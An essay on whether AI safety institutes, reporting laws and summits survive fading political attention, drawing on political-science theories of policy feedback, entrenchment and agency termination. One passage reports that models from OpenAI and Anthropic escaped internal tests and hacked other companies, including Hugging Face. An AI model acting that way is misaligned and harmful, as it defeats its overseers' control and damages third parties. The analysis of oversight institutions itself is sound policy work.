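# Do AI safety institutions last once political attention fades?

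## The question, and how attention to AI risk rose, fell and returned

AI safety institutions are the public bodies, legal duties and international meetings through which governments try to find and limit the dangers of advanced AI. Almost all date from 2023 or later. Britain and the United States founded institutes that test new models for dangerous abilities. The European Union and several American states passed laws that require developers to report on risks. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first of a series of AI summits.

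Governments did most of this while AI risk was in the news and ministers were paying attention to it. Their interest fell early in 2025 and returned in 2026. The dangers these institutions are meant to catch may well appear in a year when few people in office care about them, so it matters whether an institute or a reporting law can keep working through such a year.

### Why institutions arrive in bursts

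An attention window is a limited period in which an issue is high on the political agenda and governments can create new institutions to address it. Salience is how prominent the issue is, either among ordinary people (public salience) or among officials, legislators and executives (elite salience). One often changes without the other. Salience also differs from belief, because someone can think AI is very dangerous and still never mention it when a pollster asks what the country's biggest problem is.

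A new institution needs a minister's time, a place in the legislative calendar and new funding. These are scarce and go to whatever is at the top of the political agenda. While an issue has their attention, politicians also want to show that they are acting on it, and founding an institute is an easy way to do so. Anton Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, observed that binding regulation draws organised opposition from the industries it affects, while a new institute meets little resistance at its founding.

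Leicht's 2025 essay *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* describes how AI risk gained political attention in 2023. Politicians knew that they did not understand AI. Few people could explain it to them, and many of those who could were worried about it, so politicians often heard about the risks as they learned about the technology. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met several such people and went on to found the British AI Safety Institute and host the first AI safety summit. Persuading a few leaders can get an institution built quickly, but support for it may then depend on a handful of people who can lose office.

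### The surge of 2023 and the low of 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and legislators reacted within months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics, counts 18 witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress in 2022 and 131 in 2023. It also counts mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries, which rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024.

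These figures barely show a low in 2025. Congress heard 102 witnesses on AI that year, 22% fewer than in 2023, the equivalent year of the previous two-year Congress, but still more than five times the number in 2022. The counts cover AI in general, which stayed on the agenda even though the people in power had stopped treating it mainly as a danger. The mix of witnesses hints at this change. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses rose from 27% in the 2023–24 Congress to 37% in the one that opened in 2025, while academia's fell from 25% to 15%.

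Neither series separates attention to AI risk from other attention to AI, so the evidence for when it was lowest comes from events and from the accounts of people who were lobbying at the time. In January 2025 the new Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required reports from developers of advanced models, and replaced it with an order on American dominance in AI. In February the summit series moved to Paris, where the organisers had dropped "safety" from the title and called the event the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone used the two summits as the best illustration of how policymakers' interest had "waxed and waned", and suggested several possible causes: changes of government, competing priorities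 and a sharper sense of rivalry over AI.

Many Americans still believed AI was dangerous after politicians lost interest. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Of these, 53% answered somewhat or very likely, and 63% said the same of AI escaping human control. The respondents did not rank these risks against other issues. Leicht pointed out earlier that year that safety regulation polls well when pollsters ask about it directly, but drops out when people have to choose the issues they care about most.

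### The return in 2026

Elite attention came back first. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from general release. By May the White House was considering more oversight of AI models, possibly including clearance before release. A day after reports of this, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described the shift as a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

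Voters had not made AI a priority. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% picked AI or data centres as one of the three issues that would matter most to Americans in the November midterm elections, while 93% picked the cost of living. Voter polls supported their judgement. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), a May survey of 1,500 likely voters in contested districts, 1% named AI as the top priority for Congress. Gallup (2026) asks about 1,200 adults each month to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list of answers. The nearest category to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", reached 1% in April and rounded to zero in every other month from January to July.

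The best evidence of the gap between belief and priority comes from a poll that measured both. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the end of May. It found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

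Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported research that seems to point the other way. The polling firm Blue Rose found that AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue. But an issue can outrank all three and still be very small, since abortion and the environment each stood at 1% in Gallup's July list, and guns were lower. The Blue Rose respondents were worried about the economy and inequality, a different concern from the one that led to the safety institutes.

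In July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal tests and hacked other companies, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nationwide protests against data centres took place the same month. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

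Similar resignations had drawn far less attention. Fortune (2026) compiled view counts on X. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that the world was in peril, drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. The periods differ, Coxon's wording was starker, and a media tour began the same day, so the ratio is not a measure of concern. Still, a hundredfold difference within seven months is hard to attribute to wording. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, attributed the greater attention to the Hugging Face break-in, which gave people a concrete case of AI doing something criminal, and to unease about data centres and jobs.

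This raised elite attention further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing at the frontier", and members of Congress demanded regulation, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Over the following weeks, issues of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) led with a US–China dialogue on AI and a White House accord signed by six AI companies. Pollsters had also begun to compare the parties on AI. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported that slightly more voters trusted Republicans to handle it, a lead too small for either party to own the issue.

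In mid-September, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #81* that AI risk was soaring in public salience, which was true of what people read and talked about. It rose much less as a voting priority. In late October, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were the leading issues. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Voters did object to AI close to home, with 72% opposing an AI data centre in their own community in a poll cited by EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). But opposing a local data centre does not imply support for a government office that tests models for bioweapons knowledge, which these voters may never have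 heard of.

So the period of low attention that matters for these institutions ran from about January 2025 to May 2026, when elites were less focused on AI risk. The public had never treated it as a high priority, so public concern had little room to fall.

### Was the 2023 window overestimated?

Leicht's two essays are the clearest statement of the view that it was. In the first, written in December 2024, before the low had properly begun, Leicht judged the window "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". Safety advocates had used it to press for binding rules on systems that did not exist yet. Such rules impose burdens at once and bring benefits later, if at all, so their supporters have to make frightening predictions. When those predictions fail to come true on time, officials discount the next warning. The fights over these rules, above all the one over California's failed bill SB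 1047, also left behind an organized opposition with its arguments ready. Leicht counted the safety institutes as the main success of the period and thought that advocates should have used the window to fund them, write them into law and protect them, so that they would have credibility when the next window opened.

The 2025 essay is gloomier. Experts could no longer win by being the first to explain AI, because politicians now had their own views and knew which side each expert had taken. Safety policy also had none of the usual sources of political strength. People didn't vote on it, no party had adopted it, and it wasn't cheap enough to pass quietly with votes from both sides. Its association with the Democrats was strong enough to provoke Republican retaliation but too weak for Democrats to fight for it.

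Later events support much of this. The 2026 polls strongly support the claim about priorities, and a second window opened, driven by real incidents. The 2025 essay was too pessimistic in treating the setback as more than temporary, since the White House changed course within about fifteen months. Leicht acknowledges that waiting for a better window makes sense only if AI's dangers grow gradually and give some warning. Anyone who expects a sudden jump should have pushed harder in 2023.

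### What would count as lasting

An institution has persisted if it still performs the task it was set up to do, with enough people and money to do so, after the attention that led to its creation has gone. This can be checked with six indicators.

| Indicator | What to check | What a loss looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Whether it rests on an act of the legislature or on an executive decision | A new government revokes it with a signature |
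| Budget | Money granted and spent each year | Funding lapses, or depends on transfers from other programmes |
| Staff and leadership | Headcount, technical specialists, a director in post | Long vacancies, testers leaving for industry |
| Mandate | The tasks in its founding document and later revisions | Severe risks drop off the list |
| Published output | Evaluations, guidance and reports, and how often they appear | Silence, or work on other subjects |
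| Use by decision-makers | Whether ministers, regulators or developers act on the findings | Reports that nobody answers |

For a reporting law, the relevant staff and budget belong to the office that enforces it. For a summit, they belong to the host government and any secretariat that continues the work between meetings.

Together, the indicators point to one of five outcomes. An institution is abolished when it loses its legal basis and no successor takes over its task. It is hollowed out when it still exists in name and in law but loses much of its staff, money, leadership or output. It is redirected when it keeps its resources but uses them for a different task. It is renamed when its name changes but little else does, and strengthened when it gains money, a firmer legal basis or wider powers for its original task. Redirection is hard to identify because a body can grow and drop its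 original purpose in the same year, so the test is how much of the old work continues. Timing also matters, because an institute's expansion in the autumn of 2026, when AI was prominent in the news, does not show that it could survive a period of low attention such as 2025.

A change of name does not show whether an institution's work has changed. The Trump administration took the word "safety" out of the US institute's name in 2025, and observers expected it to turn to promoting AI. According to Axios, the institute went on testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek. The summits also dropped "safety" from their name that year, but their subject did change. Leicht warned safety advocates against relabelling their existing programme "AI security" in the hope that Republicans would not recognise it.

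### Two rival expectations

On one view, institutions create their own supporters. An institute hires specialists who want their work to continue. Developers learn to use its tests and prefer one competent office to several clumsy ones. Security agencies come to rely on its findings, and foreign counterparts expect to have someone to contact. These groups have reasons to support the institute even when AI is out of the news. If this view is right, budgets and output should hold up reasonably well through 2025 and early 2026, and when someone proposes to cut an institution, identifiable users should object, including some with no prior commitment to AI safety.

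The opposing view is that institutions weaken as political attention fades. Their benefits are spread across everyone and consist largely of disasters that do not happen, so few people have a reason to lobby for them. Their costs fall on a small number of rich companies, which notice even small compliance burdens. This imbalance does little harm while the public or the prime minister is paying attention, but once they stop, the opponents remain and the founders have moved on. On this view, cuts, vacancies and narrower mandates should follow within a year or two of the fall in attention, and only renewed attention should bring recovery.

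The low of 2025 is an imperfect test between the two. It lasted only about fifteen months, which is short for a bureaucracy. In the United States it also began with a change of president, so an institution that suffered there may have done so because of its association with Biden rather than because attention had faded. These causes are easier to separate in Britain, where Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, before the low. At the end of that year, Leicht still described the new ministers as mostly upholding their predecessors' commitments on AI safety.

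## Why some institutions outlast the attention that created them

Political scientists have argued over both of these expectations for half a century, mostly by studying American pensions, taxes and pollution laws. To see where their theories differ, suppose a president, alarmed by a run of news stories, signs an executive order that sets up a testing unit of thirty people in the Commerce Department. The unit's only instruction is to assess the risks of advanced AI. The department pays for it out of its existing budget. Three AI companies agree to let the unit examine new models before release, and each can withdraw at any time. Eighteen months later, AI has dropped out of the news and a different president is in office.

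### Attention cycles and policy windows

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, gave the standard account of how attention fades. Public concern about most domestic problems passes through five stages. At first only experts and a few interest groups worry about the problem, though it may already be serious. Then dramatic events alarm the public, and people become confident that the problem can be fixed quickly. In the third stage they learn how much a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it feels threatening, and others get bored. By this time a newer issue is usually drawing attention. In the last stage the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

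This last stage differs from the first because institutions created during the alarm remain. Downs wrote that these "almost always persist and often have some impact", and gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Johnson's War on Poverty. But Richard Nixon set out to dismantle the office in 1973 and Congress soon replaced it, though Head Start and other programmes it had launched continued in other departments.

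Downs did not really explain why institutions should persist. AI also differs from the problems he had in mind, such as poverty and racism, which are usually at their worst before the public notices them. If a problem is already easing, an office that works quietly on a small budget may be enough. But the dangers of AI grow as models improve, whether or not anyone is paying attention, so an institute that stays the same size falls behind.

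John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain when institutions get created. It describes three streams that run largely independently: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and changes of government. A policy window opens when the three come together, and it usually closes soon. *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, uses American immigration to show that a prominent problem is not enough, since everyone talks about it but Congress has put forward hardly any proposals beyond a border wall. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) examined the history of American federal organisations and found that organisational activity peaked while public concern was highest or just afterwards.

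If Downs is right, the hypothetical unit survives on a small scale and gets another chance at the next scare. Kingdon's theory doesn't cover survival, but it explains why the unit's legal basis is so weak. The president had time only for an executive order before the policy window closed. A firmer legal basis would have to wait for the next window, and the unit's supporters would need a bill ready when it opened.

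### How an institution can make its own supporters

Research on policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on later politics, offers an explanation for why some institutions last. Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) reviewed this research and grouped it by two mechanisms. Policies have resource effects when they distribute money, skills, access or authority, changing what people can do and have reason to want. They have interpretive effects when they change what people know or believe. Either kind can influence officials, organised groups or the general public.

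The resource effects on groups are the easiest to see. After Congress made Civil War veterans' pensions more generous, the veterans organised to demand more. In Sweden the government let trade unions run the unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union. An institution's constituency is the people and organisations that gain from it in this way and will defend it.

Officials gain skills from running a policy, and those skills can affect what a government does next. During the Depression, Sweden already had an administration that ran public works, so it could move on to large job-creation schemes, whereas Britain had offices that paid unemployment benefit and mostly paid more of it. Pierson thought the evidence for effects on officials was weaker than for effects on groups, and he expected effects on officials mainly where a policy demands specialised and intrusive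 work. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is that kind of work.

Interpretive effects can help or hurt a policy. Officials tend to reuse a tool that seems to have worked and avoid ones that seem to have failed. American middle-class reformers saw the veterans' pensions as a scandal of political patronage, which made them wary of new federal social spending for decades. For the general public, Pierson borrowed two tests from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. Voters react to a policy if they can see its results (visibility) and can connect those results to something the government did (traceability). A testing unit does badly on both, because the public doesn't see the disasters it prevents but may hear widely of its failures. Pierson's example is NASA, whose supporters hoped that crewed shuttle flights would keep the public interested in space. Because the flights attracted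 attention, the loss of *Challenger* gravely damaged the agency's reputation.

Feedback can also create opponents. American regulation in the early 1970s covered many industries at once. Executives who had thought of themselves as steelmakers or grocers found that they had common interests, and they built lobbies such as the Business Roundtable.

Pierson hypothesises that policy feedback matters most in fields where few organised groups exist yet, because a small early advantage tends to grow. In the early 1960s, for example, the American government set up state commissions on the status of women. These were a weak measure by most standards, but they subsidised communication within a women's movement that had hardly any organisations of its own, and influenced how it developed. The hypothesis suits AI well because AI policy in 2023 had similarly few organised groups.

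### Increasing returns

Besides attracting defenders, some policies make every alternative harder to switch to with each year that passes. Social scientists call this increasing returns. The idea comes from the economics of technology, where the usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which stayed dominant because typists and manufacturers had already settled on it. Pierson took four conditions for increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur. Set-up costs are high, so people are reluctant to pay them twice. People get better at using the system over time. The system is more useful to each user when others use it too. And people adopt whatever they expect others to adopt, so a belief that something will last helps it last.

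American public pensions meet these conditions. Today's workers pay for today's pensioners, so a switch to private savings would force one generation to pay twice, for its parents and for itself. This kept Ronald Reagan from restructuring the system. Margaret Thatcher had similar ambitions and succeeded, because Britain's earnings-related pension scheme was too young to create much of a double payment. Pierson later argued in *Path Dependence, Increasing Returns, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is even more prone to such lock-in than markets are, since no competitor drives a poor institution out of business and politicians often deliberately make rules hard to change.

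The invented unit has a little of all this. Its staff learn something from each model they test. Secure computers and security clearances take time to arrange. If foreign governments adopt its methods, companies can prepare for one set of tests instead of several. But the unit is weakest on expectations, because everyone knows that a new president can revoke the order. A company therefore has little reason to build its procedures around the unit, and a good engineer has little reason to leave a well-paid job for it. Pierson's theory predicts survival only if these investments build up before the first serious threat, and eighteen months is a very short time for that to happen.

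### Reforms that stick and reforms that unravel

Eric Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows six American reforms in the years after Congress passed them. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, described them as made for the general public, without the backing of powerful interest groups and often against the interests of politicians. AI safety is in much the same position. Patashnik argues that such a reform lasts when the affected groups reorganise around it and invest on the assumption that it will stay. A reform can end up reversed, eroded, entrenched or reconfigured.

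Repeal is the quickest way to undo a reform. In 1988 Congress extended health insurance for the elderly and charged the elderly for it. Richer pensioners, many of whom already had the coverage, protested, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. Erosion is slower and harder to notice. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was widely praised for removing many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but members of Congress still had every incentive to grant new ones. By 2005 the tax code had undergone more than 15,000 changes, according to Kamarck's book review *Reinventing Reform*. The farm reform of 1996 also eroded, and large subsidies had returned by 2002.

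A reform becomes entrenched when the groups involved stay much the same but have invested too much in it to go back. Patashnik's example is the trading system for acid rain emissions, in which power companies hold permits that would be worthless if Congress scrapped it. Reconfiguration goes further because the groups themselves change. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also scheduled the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected them from competition. Airlines that could not adapt merged or failed. Those that remained had built their business on the new rules, and the coalition that might have restored the old ones no longer existed.

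The testing unit's future depends heavily on what the three companies have done in those eighteen months. A company that hires people to work with the unit, plans its releases around the tests and quotes the results to customers would lose something if the unit closed, while one that just sends over a login a week before launch would not. The terms of the arrangement favour the second kind of company, so Patashnik's theory predicts erosion, with the unit getting access later, for less time and to fewer models.

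### Why feedback often fails

*The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) argues that scholars had come to take policy feedback too much for granted. Many policies never acquire a constituency, often because of how politicians designed them.

Some programmes don't last because their benefits are too small for anyone to defend. In the 1960s the Model Cities programme was supposed to concentrate money on about a dozen poor cities. To win votes, its sponsors widened it until 227 congressional districts were eligible, with no increase in total funding. Nobody got enough to fight for, and the programme was absorbed into another funding stream a few years later. Other programmes are vulnerable because their benefits come too late, though they can recover. Workers began paying Social Security taxes in 1937 but would have received no pensions until 1942, and within a few years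 the programme's supporters feared for its survival. Congress rescued it by raising the payments and starting them in 1940.

How a law passes also affects whether it lasts. Patashnik and Zelizer cite statistical work by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, who found that Congress is more likely to amend a law later if many members voted against it. A party-line vote may be worse, because the losing party is a permanent organisation with reasons to keep opposing the law.

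A crisis makes it easier to create an institution, but opponents can later argue for closing it because the crisis is over. Congress set up the Civilian Conservation Corps in 1933 to give work to unemployed young men. It treated the corps as temporary, gave it no secure place in the bureaucracy, and lost interest once the men were needed for the war. Patashnik and Zelizer expected opponents to make much the same argument about the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial regulation law that followed the 2008 crash. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61% of the 280 rule-making deadlines that had passed under the act. Industry lobbying had slowed them down, and Republicans in Congress had refused to give them much more money, a tactic few voters notice.

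The hypothetical unit has most of these weaknesses. It is tiny, was created in response to a scare, has invisible benefits, and carries the last president's name. Its one advantage is that it costs so little and requires so little of anyone that few people will bother to attack it. If this account is right, the unit will probably end through neglect.

### Who gains from a safety testing body?

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson proposed working out who will fight over a policy by looking at whether its costs and its benefits each fall on a small group that notices them or are spread so thinly that nobody does.

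| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to nearly everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as employers and unions do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must rouse the public against an organised opponent, as with pollution control |
| **Costs fall on nearly everyone** | Client politics: the winners lobby and the losers hardly notice, as with farm subsidies | Majoritarian politics: no group has a special stake, so general opinion decides, as with old-age pensions |

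A body with the power to stop the release of a dangerous model fits the view that AI safety institutions weaken as attention fades. But that view treats all AI safety institutions alike.

The voluntary unit, by contrast, places little burden on the companies and may benefit them considerably through free testing by people with access to classified information, early warning of embarrassing flaws, and a government contact who understands the product. Defence and intelligence agencies learn what the newest models can do. These benefits go to a few, and taxpayers don't notice what they pay for them. So the unit drifts towards client politics, the most comfortable position for an agency, but its clients are the companies it is supposed to test.

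Pierson describes how agencies in regulated industries come to depend on information and skilled people that the industry controls, which gives the industry's wishes more weight. An AI safety unit that can examine models only with companies' permission is an extreme case. It can survive by never finding anything that would make a company withdraw that permission, but it would then persist only in name.

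Wilson's table should be used with caution. Pierson doubted that any scheme of policy types could predict politics, because a single policy has many features and its effects depend on the parties and institutions around it. The testing unit, for example, fits two of the table's categories, depending on whether one counts its benefit to the public or to the companies.

### How institutions change without closing

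The theories so far mostly treat institutions as either surviving or ending. *Explaining Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) examines slower transformations. Britain's Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish the House of Lords but never did. Over the following century, governments of different parties cut its powers, added life peers and removed most of the hereditary ones. These changes gradually turned a chamber of aristocrats into a notable defender of civil liberties.

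Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four ways that institutions change. In displacement, new rules replace the old ones. In layering, people add new rules on top of or alongside the old ones, as when a government adds voluntary private pensions to a public scheme and hopes that people will switch. In drift, the rules stay the same while the world changes, so the rules have less effect. In Japan, for example, the Liberal Democrats long benefited from electoral districts that nobody had redrawn as people moved to the cities. In conversion, people use an existing institution for new purposes, as new leaders did when they shifted the YMCA from a religious mission to general community work.

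Two conditions predict the mode. The first is how easily defenders of the existing arrangement can block change, either because many bodies must consent or because one powerful actor can refuse. The second is how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing the rules. The table applies this scheme to four versions of the testing unit.

| | Little discretion in applying the rules | Much discretion |
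|---|---|---|
| **Change is easy to block** | **Layering.** An act of Congress lists the tests. Opponents cannot repeal it, so they add a second duty, such as promoting AI exports. | **Drift.** An act tells the unit to assess risks. Nobody repeals it and nobody updates the tests, which new models outgrow. |
| **Change is hard to block** | **Displacement.** An executive order lists the tests. A new president replaces it with a different order. | **Conversion.** An executive order tells the unit to assess risks. A new president decides which risks count. |

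The unit as first described is in the bottom right corner, so Mahoney and Thelen's theory predicts conversion, a more specific forecast than the others give. A new president who inherits thirty skilled people and a vague order has little reason to sack them when they could study foreign models, help companies win contracts or look for political bias in chatbots. But the theory doesn't cover a president who revokes the order without replacing it, because displacement means putting new rules in place of old ones.

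Discretion can help an institution as well. The law that created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964 was deliberately weak so that it could get through Congress. The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly enough to turn it into one of the strongest regimes of its kind in the world. The officials could appeal to organised allies and judges, whereas a testing unit with voluntary access has neither.

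Mahoney and Thelen also describe "parasitic symbionts", people who depend on an institution while weakening it. In Kenya, swindlers sold forged land titles, which worked only as long as buyers trusted real ones. An AI company could similarly advertise that the government had tested its model while giving the testers less and less of what they need. It would want the testing unit to stay open so that it could keep making that claim.

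### Entrenchment in law and in politics

Entrenchment is the process by which an institution becomes legally or politically hard to undo. The two kinds do not always occur together. Legal entrenchment raises the number of people who must agree to abolish or change the institution. The first step is statutory footing, which means that legislation, and not only an executive decision, establishes the institution and its powers. Legislators can add fixed terms for directors, compulsory deadlines or funding outside the yearly budget. An institution is politically entrenched when enough people would be angry or lose money if it were abolished.

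Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast put great faith in legal protections. They argue that today's majority knows it will lose power one day, so it writes procedures that constrain its successors. Patashnik and Zelizer call this "deck stacking" and think it works less well than it seems. The losing side usually gets some of its own wishes into the law, and later majorities can change what earlier ones wrote. For example, America's 2010 health reform created a board to control spending on Medicare, the insurance programme for the elderly. The government had to carry out the board's recommendations unless Congress passed an alternative. Hardly anyone outside Washington wanted the board, and several industries hated it. Congress abolished it in 2018, before it had any members.

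A law can remain in force while people lose the rights it protects. After the Civil War, three constitutional amendments ended slavery and promised Black Americans citizenship and the vote. No ordinary majority could repeal them. But the courts were unsympathetic, and once federal troops left the South, southern states took the vote away through violence and their own laws.

American agencies have a more ordinary weakness, which is that their funding requires a separate law. Congress permits a body and its funding through an authorisation, then provides the money through an appropriation. An act establishing the testing unit would stop a president from abolishing it alone, but would not pay its staff. A hostile or merely indifferent Congress could leave the unit legally in place but unstaffed by not appropriating money for it.

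Statutes still matter, because an institution has to survive its first few years before it can acquire supporters, and a statute gives it that time. Companies and engineers also have more reason to invest in an institution that they can expect to exist in five years. Leicht's advice to use the 2023 window to write the institutes into law is sound for these reasons, provided that someone then uses the time to give other people a stake in them.

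### Can anyone predict feedback in advance?

One objection to most of this is that it can explain any outcome. If an agency survives, a researcher can always find somebody who benefited and call them its constituency, and if it dies, the researcher can say the constituency was too weak. Campbell (2012), reviewing work on how policies affect public opinion, complained that scholars had mostly studied cases in which feedback had occurred, which cannot show how often it occurs. Pierson had similarly admitted in 1993 that persuasive examples were easy to find but general rules about when to expect them were rare.

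Scholars have answered this partly by studying failures. Of the six reforms Patashnik studied, Congress repealed one almost at once and two others eroded over the years. Scholars also compare cases such as Reagan and Thatcher, who wanted similar things but faced pension systems of different ages. Patashnik and Zelizer write that feedback "loads the dice" without settling the outcome. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, want policy analysts to judge before a law passes whether it is likely to build or undermine its own support, much as they already estimate its cost.

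Patashnik and Zelizer wrote in 2013 that the 2010 health reform would need years of administrative work, and most likely a Democratic victory in 2016, to become secure. The Democrats lost that election, leaving Republicans in control of the presidency and both houses of Congress, but the Republican attempt at repeal still failed in the Senate by one vote. Patashnik and Zelizer had also pointed out that hospitals and insurers preferred the new system to the old one, and that hospitals had already pushed some Republican governors into accepting federal money under it. They were right about where support would come from but underestimated its strength, as hospitals and several of those governors opposed repeal in 2017.

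One can test the feedback theory fairly on an AI institution by listing, before attention falls, who would lose something definite if the institution closed, and how much. For the invented unit the list is short: thirty employees, perhaps a few officials in the security agencies, and any company that relies on the tests. If the unit kept its staff, budget and original task through several years of indifference even though nobody on the list defended it, the theory's prediction would have been wrong. It would also be evidence against the theory if the unit shrank or changed its purpose despite loud protests from everyone on the list.

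## What happened to earlier bodies created in moments of alarm

AI safety institutions are too new for anyone to know how long they usually last. But governments have founded hundreds of other bodies, and political scientists have tracked how many closed, when, and under which leaders.

### How often American agencies close

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman tested the long-accepted view that government agencies almost never die. Of the 175 agencies in the federal executive departments in 1923, 27 (about 15%) no longer existed in 1973.

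Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that this method favours survivors. An agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears on neither the 1923 list nor the 1973 list. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the departments, which may be easier to close. Lewis quotes the result as 27 closures among 421 agencies, which makes agencies look almost immortal, but 246 of those agencies were newer ones that Kaufman counted only because they were open in 1973. Without them the closure rate is 15%, and even that is probably too low for new agencies, since those on the 1923 list had already got through their first years.

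Lewis instead followed agencies from their founding. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory of current and abolished agencies, to identify 426 that opened between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had closed, though Lewis gives the share as 62%.

Lewis then estimated how different circumstances changed an agency's chance of closing in a given year. That chance was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president at its founding. If one party controlled both the White House and Congress when an agency was founded, its chance of closing more than tripled once the other party controlled both. War also raised the chance sharply, because presidents reorganise the government to fight. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those based on executive action. Part of that difference may arise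 because Congress is more likely to legislate for bodies that already have wide support.

Party turnover affects programmes as well as the agencies that run them. *After Enactment* (Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, 2010) tracked US federal domestic programmes set up between 1971 and 2003. A programme was more likely to end or shrink when the party make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that enacted it. In Britain, between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had founded, while missing performance targets had no measurable effect on whether an agency survived.

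### The age of greatest risk

Anthony Downs, who described the attention cycle, also argued that agencies are most at risk just after their founding and become safer as they gain allies. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, instead expected hardly any agencies to close right after their founding. Politicians who create an agency do not know whether it will do its job well or follow their wishes, and they learn mostly from rare, visible failures. Closing it is expensive and practically irreversible, so they have reason to wait for more evidence. On this reasoning, the risk rises as failures come to light, then falls because most of the surviving agencies have proved themselves.

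Carpenter and Lewis tested this on 398 agencies from the same data, 227 of which had closed. They excluded agencies that Congress or the president had meant to be temporary. The risk of closure was highest at about five years, but the timing is uncertain. In one of their models, the risk in year two was not clearly different from the risk in year five. Other models put the peak somewhat later, and the paper's conclusion puts it at twelve years. The low risk at the beginning is also uncertain, because the difference between the first year and the fifth is significant only at the 10% level. The data contradict the idea that an agency gets steadily safer from its first day, but they do not confirm the explanation, because Carpenter and Lewis did not check whether closures followed failures.

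They also found that agencies were less likely to close when the budget deficit was large. Closing an agency costs money at first, in severance pay and the transfer of its functions, though politicians usually defend closures as savings. An agency's risk of closure also depended heavily on how it was created. Their estimates imply that, compared with agencies created by executive order, those created by departmental order had a hazard of closure about a third lower, and those created by statute about two-thirds lower.

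None of these studies separates agencies founded in a panic from those founded in calmer years. Peters and Hogwood's work on peaks of organisational activity comes closest. They sorted 2,071 changes in federal organisations between 1933 and 1982 into foundings, closures and replacements, in which a new body takes over a similar problem or clientele. After a burst of foundings, replacements usually became more common. In commerce, where the New Deal had created many agencies, replacements rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. Governments that create agencies quickly in a crisis apparently have to start replacing them soon afterwards.

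Activity was on average 66% higher after a peak than before it in the five policy areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the two periods. This supports Downs's claim that a problem does not return to its earlier obscurity. But they counted changes by decade and did not follow individual agencies, so they could not tell whether agencies created at the height of public concern last as long as others.

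### International organisations and the "zombie" problem

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that 218 of 561 intergovernmental bodies founded between 1815 and 2005, or 39%, had ceased to exist by 2015. An older dataset ending in 2005 had put the share at 34%. Scholars of international relations had also tended to assume that organisations last. Organisations lasted longer if their membership was global rather than regional, and if they had several broad functions rather than one narrow task.

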